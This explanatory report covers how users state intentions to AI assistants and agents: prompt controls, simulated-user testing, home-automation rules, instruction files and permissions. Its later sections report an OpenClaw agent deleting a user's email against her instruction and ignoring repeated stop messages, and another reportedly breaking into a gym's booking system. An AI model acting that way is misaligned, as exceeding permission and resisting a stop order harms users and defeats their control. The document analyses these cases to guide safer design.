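Some intentions are hard to put into words. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues asked a chat assistant for a shorter text, hoping for half the original length, and got a fifth of it. Their technique, Malleable Prompting, turns phrases in a prompt into controls. If a user asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs, it can attach a slider to "funny" and a counter to "three". It can also suggest preferences the user hasn't mentioned.

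The slider works on the model's probabilities for the next piece of text. The software calculates these once with the word "funny" in the prompt and once without it, and uses the difference:

log *p*(λ) = log *p*(without) + λ × [log *p*(with) − log *p*(without)].

With λ at 0 the word has no effect, and at 1 it has its normal effect, but the slider goes up to 3. Suppose that without "funny" the model is four times as likely to write "device" as "gizmo", and that with it the two are equally likely. At a setting of 2, "gizmo" becomes four times as likely as "device", and at 3, sixteen times. The software also highlights the words that each slider has made more or less likely. Moving a slider changed the probabilities of highlighted words in the predicted direction 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for other words. The highlighting gives users a rough version of the trace that prompts normally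 lack. But the method needs direct access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers ran it on a small open model.

The 12 participants used language models every day and rated themselves as fairly experienced at prompting, so the study included no non-experts. Each had to reproduce three successive versions of an email or an explanation, matching four preferences in each version. They did one task with the controls and another by chat alone. A rater who did not know which method had produced each text scored how many of the preferences it met.

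| | With controls | Chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences met, out of 4 | 3.61 | 3.31 |
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 6.25 | 4.08 |
| Ease of comparing versions, out of 7 | 6.58 | 3.08 |

Results improved by a statistically significant but small amount, less than a third of one preference. How people felt improved much more. Chat alone already met 83% of the preferences, which left little room to do better. The tasks probably also favoured the controls, because the researchers defined the target texts by the same kinds of preference that the controls adjust. Most participants liked the controls for matters of style, but eight of the 12 preferred just typing when a task was simple and well defined.

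Ziegler and colleagues found a much larger difference in a study of map-makers. Each of the 18 participants tried to reproduce a published map in three ways, with a 30-minute limit for each.

| | Finished | Median time | Workload, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons and sliders | 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| Buttons and sliders plus typed requests | 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| Typed requests only | 9 | Over 30 min | 10.0 |

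For the last method, participants used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, with GPT-5. The map software could produce only valid maps, while Copilot wrote code that could fail in many ways, and over half of the participants at some point got no visible map. This made the comparison between buttons and words unfair, and Ziegler and colleagues say they were not trying to decide which was better. Adding typed requests to the buttons didn't help people finish faster, and the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

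Participants seem to have learned what to ask for from the map software's buttons, which is the more relevant result for people who write prompts. Those who had used the map software first often built their later requests to Copilot around the software's categories, such as the type of map and the property that determines the colour. Of the four near-novice programmers who finished the task with Copilot, three had used the map software beforehand. That is a tiny number, but the explanation is plausible because a menu shows people which decisions they need to make.

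A form for building tutoring bots could do the same for the teacher. If it had a setting labelled "When a pupil gives the right answer" with the options "confirm it" and "ask the pupil to check", she would have to make the decision she overlooked. The educators studied by Xiao and colleagues mostly wrote about what their template had a slot for, so the contents of such a form would probably matter a great deal. However, its designer would have to foresee each decision, and no form can list them all, so it would also need some space for plain language.

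### Testing on simulated users

PromptDecipher relies on simulated pupils because real ones aren't available while the teacher is writing. Simulated users are cheap, can be used for as long as needed, and may send messages the teacher would never have thought of. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were told to contact a customer-service agent that ran on GPT-4o and return an order or complete a similar task. A language model had already played the customer five times in each task. The researchers chose 18 tasks, three for each number of times the agent had succeeded in those five runs, from zero to five.

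American participants completed the tasks 45.2% of the time. The simulated customers averaged 50% because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. The averages are close, but the simulations underestimated people's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the simulated customers had always failed, real people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where the simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time, real people succeeded 39.0% of the time. Across all six levels of difficulty, the average gap between real and simulated success rates was 15.1 percentage points.

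Some of this gap is probably due to chance. A task that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, so a second batch of simulated customers would have completed some of the "impossible" tasks too. The differences in behaviour are clearer. Simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and they asked questions about twice as often.

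Conversations with simulated customers and with real people also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people. Real people misunderstood, left things out or did only part of what was needed. An author who tests her assistant on simulated users will therefore see too little of how it responds when people are unclear. This is a serious gap for a homework helper, because pupils who need help with algebra often can't explain what they don't understand.

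The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the agent also succeeded less often. A bot that has passed its simulated tests may still serve some pupils worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, in English and in retail, so the gaps may be a different size in tutoring. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite narrowed the gap for some groups, which suggests that the simulations can be improved.

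Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. If a simulated pupil gets the helper to hand over a solution, a real pupil probably can too. Simulated users are much less useful for showing that faults are rare, but a tool that lets an author publish once her simulated cases have passed relies on them to show this.

### Better results or only better feelings

The evidence for the remedies differs in kind as well as in strength.

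| Remedy | Did results improve? | Did people feel better about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Practising requirements | Yes, by 19.1 points against 0.7 | Several said it helped them organise what they wanted |
| 45-minute prompting lesson | Perhaps, by 10.8 points against 1.1 | Yes, significantly more confident |
| Controls made from a prompt | Yes, slightly | Yes, much more in control |
| Buttons and sliders for maps | Yes, all finished instead of half | Yes, under half the reported workload |
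| Reusing one's own past prompts | Only in tests on stored conversations | Not tested with the finished system |
| Correcting replies | Not tested in the demonstration paper | Not tested in the demonstration paper |

Every remedy has some evidence beyond satisfaction, but the 45-minute lesson has little, because only its effect on confidence was statistically significant. Practice with requirements has the best evidence of improving prompts. The result for maps is larger, but it comes from software designed for a single kind of task, and such software is hard to design for something as open-ended as a tutor.

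All four trials were small (12 to 55 participants) and measured people within a single session, so it is not known whether those who practised stating requirements still wrote better prompts a month later. More importantly, none of the trials released an assistant to its intended users and measured how it behaved. Participants were copying an application, an email or a map, so somebody else had already decided what the result should be.

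Of the studies in earlier sections, the experiment by Liu and colleagues came closest to filling this gap. Its added rules improved educators' bots without teaching the educators anything. If that result holds up, a platform can use a few good defaults to correct mistakes that many authors make. Training and testing tools would then be most useful for decisions that vary between authors, such as whether a homework helper should give a pupil the answer.

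## Standing instructions for agents that act on the user's behalf

An agent makes the same kinds of decisions as the homework helper, but it acts on them before anyone reads the result. A bad hint does harm only if a pupil believes it, but a payment to the wrong person has already left the account by the time the user finds out. Some mistakes, such as filing an invoice in the wrong folder, are easy to reverse, while others are permanent.

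The easiest way to find out what one wants is to look at a wrong result, but when an agent acts on a user's behalf, she may have to bear the consequences of the mistake that reveals a gap in her instructions. Those instructions also have to work months later, when she may have forgotten what she wrote.

### An order to pay the landlord

Suppose a tenant pays her landlord rent plus a share of the building's heating. The total changes every month, so she can't set up a fixed automatic payment at her bank. She gives an agent access to her email and bank account and tells it, "When my landlord writes, pay what is due." A friend would probably find this instruction clear.

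The arrival of a message is an event that happens at one moment, while rent being due is a state that lasts until she pays. Suppose the landlord sends a bill on the 20th for payment on the 1st, and a reminder on the 28th. The agent could pay as soon as the bill arrives or wait until the 1st. If it pays at once and keeps no record, it may mistake the reminder for a second bill. If the landlord forgets to write, the rent is still due but nothing prompts the agent to pay it.

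The instruction's scope is unclear too. "My landlord" may or may not include the letting agency. A message from the landlord's address with new bank details could come from a fraudster who has got into his email. "What is due" could mean what the lease requires or what the landlord claims, and these differ if he bills her £400 for a window she didn't break.

She has also set no limit, so a misplaced decimal point could turn £1,040 into £10,400. She hasn't told the agent when to ask her, or what to do if she doesn't answer before the due date. She also hasn't said when the order ends, and she may forget to cancel it when she moves out.

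### How people misread home-automation rules

Researchers studied how people confuse events with states before language models could act on users' behalf. Services such as IFTTT, short for "if this then that", let people without programming skills automate their homes and online accounts with rules that pair a trigger with an action. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, ran two online studies of such rules, with 60 and 42 people in the United States. Just over half of each group had never programmed.

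In the first study, people read rules and chose when the action would happen. If the trigger was a single event, such as the doorbell ringing, they answered 75.8% of the time that the action would start as soon as the event occurred. If it was a single state, such as rain, they answered only 36.7% of the time that the action would start as soon as the state began. For a rule that required both rain and a time between three and four o'clock, 38% thought the action could start at any moment while both were true, and 30% thought it would start once both became true.

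People also disagreed about whether an action would be undone automatically. For a rule that turned the lights on, 56% expected the lights to stay on if an event triggered the rule, but only 33% expected this if a state triggered it. In IFTTT, turning the lights off again requires a separate rule.

In the second study, people wrote rules themselves. One task was to keep the heating off as much as possible but set it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit whenever the temperature outside fell below 40. Of the 42 participants, 33 wrote the rule to turn the heating up, but only six of them also wrote one to turn it off. The other 27 participants' rules would have left the heating on after the weather warmed up. The tenant's order has a similar gap, because it doesn't expire when her lease ends.

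Another task was to send yourself an email on days when you got to work by nine o'clock. Half the participants wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which requires both events to happen at the same instant, so someone who arrived at 8:50 would get no email. Only 12 participants wrote a correct rule for this task, but 30 did when asked for an alert if anyone moved around the house during working hours, so the difficulty depends heavily on the task. The homes were imaginary, and most participants had never heard of IFTTT. People who lived with a faulty rule would notice a cold house or a missing email and fix it.

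People can't reliably find a rule's faults by reading it. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) describes an online study in which 153 people predicted what ready-made rules would do. Half the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, involving timing, control flow or mistaken expectations. Most kinds of bug made the rule's behaviour harder to predict.

Clearer wording might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reports that 85 non-programmers tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. Yet "when", like "if", may not have helped them tell the two apart. An observational study by Zancanaro et al. (2022) suggests that using both "when" and "while" does help. The tenant can avoid the problem by stating the timing outright, as in "pay each bill once, on its due date".

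Home-automation software gives each rule one fixed meaning, which users can eventually learn, whereas a language model may read the same rule differently next month. But the model would probably help the person who arrives at 8:50, because it can guess what "on time" means. It can't guess reliably where people disagree about the meaning. In the case of the rain between three and four, a model that always chose the most popular reading would still be wrong for about 62% of people.

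People also leave out conditions. Nandi and Ernst (2016), in *Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes*, used software to check 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home-automation system. The software flagged 80% of them as having too few triggers to behave correctly. Some of the owners may still have been content with their rules. McCall, Zeng and colleagues, in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed 447 people and found that they didn't always mind the patterns that checking tools flag as faults.

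### Rewriting the order

The tenant could replace her eight words with this:

> When an email from my landlord's usual address contains a new bill for rent and heating, pay it once, on the due date, to the account saved as "Landlord". Never pay more than £1,200 in a calendar month, and never use account details from a message. Don't pay for anything else, such as repairs or fees. If a bill breaks any of these rules, or you aren't sure, forward it to me and don't pay until I answer. If no bill has arrived by the 28th, tell me. Stop when my lease ends on 31 August.

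| What happens | Under the first order, the agent might | Under the second, it should |
|---|---|---|
| A bill for £1,040 arrives on the 20th, due on the 1st | Pay on either date | Pay on the 1st |
| A reminder arrives on the 28th | Pay a second time | Still pay once, on the 1st |
| The landlord's address sends new bank details | Pay the new account | Forward the message and wait |
| A bill arrives for a £400 window | Pay it | Forward the bill and wait |
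| The day after payment, a corrected bill arrives for £1,010 | Pay that as well | Forward the bill and wait |
| No bill arrives | Do nothing | Tell her on the 28th |

The order doesn't mention corrected bills, but the monthly limit still catches this one because paying both bills would come to £2,050. A limit on the outcome can cover cases its author never imagined, whereas a trigger covers only the situation it describes. There is some evidence that novices find such limits easier to write. With AutoTap, a research system for smart homes, they stated properties that should always hold and the software worked out the rules. They made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves. But McCall and colleagues found that success at writing such policies depended on the scenario. In some scenarios, more than 90% of people wrote an appropriate policy, and in others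 nobody did.

Under the second order, if the heating bill takes the total over £1,200 while she is in hospital and can't answer, the agent won't pay and the rent will be late. She has decided she would rather pay late than wrongly. No model could have made that decision for her, because a tenant whose landlord was looking for an excuse to evict her might decide the opposite.

The agent should ask more readily when a mistake would cost more. If answering a question takes about £1 worth of the user's time and a wrong payment would cost £500 to sort out, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 500. If a misfiled invoice would cost £2 to find, the agent should ask only when it is more likely than not to choose the wrong folder. A single instruction to "ask if unsure" doesn't distinguish these cases, and people who give one agent many jobs will probably need to distinguish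 them.

She can test the order without letting the agent spend money by having it report what it would do while she pays the bills herself. This is slow, since a bill comes once a month, and a year of correct reports is still compatible with a failure rate of 22%. Running the order on last year's messages is quicker, but they may not include one with new bank details. She could write such a message herself, but only because she has already thought of that case.

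### Showing an agent what to do

People can often carry out a procedure they can't describe. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that watches someone do a task on the web and turns it into a chart of steps, with a separate agent for each step. The user can edit and save the chart, then adapt it later with a sentence, for instance to research a different brand of phone.

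Twelve people aged 20 to 24 tried it. Eleven had used web agents before, but the study doesn't report whether they could program. Each did one task by demonstration, one by prompting a single agent and one by building the chart by hand. The table shows how many were satisfied with the result of their first attempt.

| Task | Demonstration | Prompt alone | Chart built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about a trip on social media | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
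| Planning a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gathering news on visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that demonstration captured what users intended better than both alternatives. These counts barely support that conclusion. The difference between nine and seven could easily be chance, building by hand did best, and demonstration beat prompting only on the easiest task. The ratings favour demonstration more clearly. On the two harder tasks, people rated their overall experience 6.13 out of 7 with demonstration and 4.00 with prompting, even though prompting had satisfied them slightly more often at the first attempt.

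Participants said that a demonstration could include judgements they wouldn't have thought to put in a prompt. The tenant might benefit too. If she always checks the heating charge against her meter before paying, she would do so in a demonstration but might not mention it in writing. But paying one ordinary bill doesn't show the agent what to do about a £400 window. Most of her rewritten order consists of conditions, and ALLOY doesn't yet support conditions, loops or recovery from errors. Its users also started each run themselves and looked at the results, so the study doesn't show how well a demonstrated procedure works when nobody is watching.

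### What happens to instruction files over time

Programmers have the most experience writing standing instructions for agents. Many keep a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. The file might tell the agent how to run the tests or which conventions to follow. Because they write code, programmers are used to stating conditions and exceptions.

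Even so, their files tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 of them from 1,925 software projects and found that they expanded through frequent small additions, much as configuration code does, and became hard to read. About three quarters included instructions for testing and more than two thirds described the project's architecture, but few set limits to keep the agent's code secure or fast. The tenant's order could also become hard to read if she adds a sentence after each mishap. By the second winter it might contain a page of exceptions, some contradictory, and still lack a monthly limit.

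It isn't clear that the files make agents more successful. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 138 real tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Each agent tried every task without a file, with an AI-generated file, and with the developers' own file, which averaged 641 words. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but either change could be due to chance. Both kinds of file made the agents take more steps, and costs rose by more than 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit, and attributes this to the agents failing for lack of skill, which information about the project couldn't fix. It mentions another study in which the files made agents faster, so the effect on cost may vary.

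The agents in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more and partly explains the extra cost. The researchers counted a task as a success if the code passed its tests, so a file that told an agent to use the team's naming style might have worked perfectly without affecting the score. They also rewrote the task descriptions to be precise, which left less for a file to add. The results are therefore a poor guide to whether standing instructions can convey preferences, which is mostly what the tenant wants from hers. The results do suggest that she should leave out anything the agent would do anyway, because it may spend effort on every sentence.

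### An agent that deleted its user's mail

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenClaw can work on its own through a user's accounts.

According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, a Finnish report, says she lost more than 200 emails. The agent later wrote that it had moved hundreds to the trash or archived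 them. People can often recover such mail, so the damage may have been smaller than "deleted" suggests.

The press accounts agree on these events, but they all rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, so they don't confirm one another. Still, she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, and the screenshots show the agent's announcement of its plan and her objections to it. The events are therefore reasonably well established, though their cause is less certain.

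Yue's explanation is compaction. When a long session reaches the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, the software replaces earlier text with a summary. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that her real inbox, far larger than her test inbox, triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent then seems to have treated clearing the inbox as its goal. But the lost instruction doesn't explain why it ignored her later messages telling it to stop. She had also gone through its instruction files beforehand and deleted every line she could find that told it to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told another user that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out.

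When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is probably not good evidence against her explanation. Her question repeated the instruction, so the model would probably have given the same reply whether or not it had the original when it was deleting mail.

Yue had tried the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox, and she said its success there had made her overconfident. She had tested far more than most of the educators did with their bots. But if her explanation is right, those tests could not have revealed the fault, because the test inbox was too small to fill the model's memory. To find the fault safely, she needed a full-size trial with nothing at stake, such as one on a copy of her whole inbox.

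### A written instruction is not a permission

Yue's instruction to wait was text given to the model, so it worked only as long as the model still had it and followed it. With an enforced permission, other software restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model writes. If the agent's access to her mail had been read-only, it could have suggested deletions but not made them. Verkkouutiset reports that OpenClaw, unlike other agents, doesn't require a person to approve its actions.

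After the incident, the agent added a rule to its memory file that it must show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. A rule in a file that the software reloads is less likely to be lost than an instruction given early in a long conversation. But the rule is still only text, and the agent can edit the file.

The tenant could have her bank enforce some of her order, depending on which controls it offers.

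| Part of her order | Can something outside the model enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Pay only the saved account | Yes, if the bank lets her restrict payments to approved payees |
| Pay no more than £1,200 a month | Yes, if the agent can reach only a separate account that she tops up by that amount |
| Wait for her answer about odd bills | Only if every payment needs her approval in the bank's app |
| Pay for rent and heating but not repairs | No, because someone has to read the bill |
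| Stop when the lease ends | Yes, if the agent's access expires on that date |

Restrictions like these have drawbacks. If the user has to approve every payment, she gains little over paying the bills herself, and after ten ordinary ones she may approve the eleventh without reading it. Designers still haven't settled how often an agent should interrupt. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) begins with a designer who can't decide whether an agent that orders coffee should keep asking the customer for input or do the job and report at the end. The researchers had 20 users of computer use agents try a mock one, secretly operated by a researcher, on shopping and booking tasks that included ambiguous requests, errors and high risks. In the resulting framework, the wording of requests is only one of four parts of the design, along with explaining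 what the agent is doing, letting the user control it, and setting her expectations. The framework lists choices for designers but doesn't show which of them prevent mistakes.

The best compromise for the tenant is probably to let the agent pay ordinary bills from the limited account and to require her approval for anything else. She also needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its reading a message. Cutting off its access to the bank would work, provided she can do it from her phone.

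### Bad instructions and disobedience

Reports of agents going wrong often group together failures that need different remedies. If the agent pays for the £400 window under the tenant's first order, the specification is at fault, because a stranger reading it couldn't tell whether it covered the window. A stranger could easily tell what Yue's instruction covered. If the software dropped that instruction, better wording would not have helped her, and it would be odd to call the model disobedient for breaking a rule it no longer had.

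A model can also exceed its limits while the instructions that set them are still in its context. Suppose the tenant's agent has her second order in its context, including the sentence about repairs, and pays for the window anyway. The order plainly covers the case, so the model is at fault, and adding another sentence may not help.

It is sometimes unclear whether the user's instructions or the model is at fault. In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Bonk (August 2026) reported that the agent had also removed someone from a waiting list. Hardly anyone who wants a place in a gym class would think to forbid such actions, so the instructions may, taken literally, have been incomplete. But a human assistant wouldn't need to be told. It seems more reasonable to expect the model's maker to train it not to break into other people's systems than to expect every user to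 forbid it.

An enforced limit works the same way whether the user forgot a rule, the software lost it or the model didn't follow it. With £1,200 in the separate account, the tenant can lose at most £1,200 in a month. The agent could still choose badly within that limit, for example by spending £400 on the window and leaving too little for the rent.
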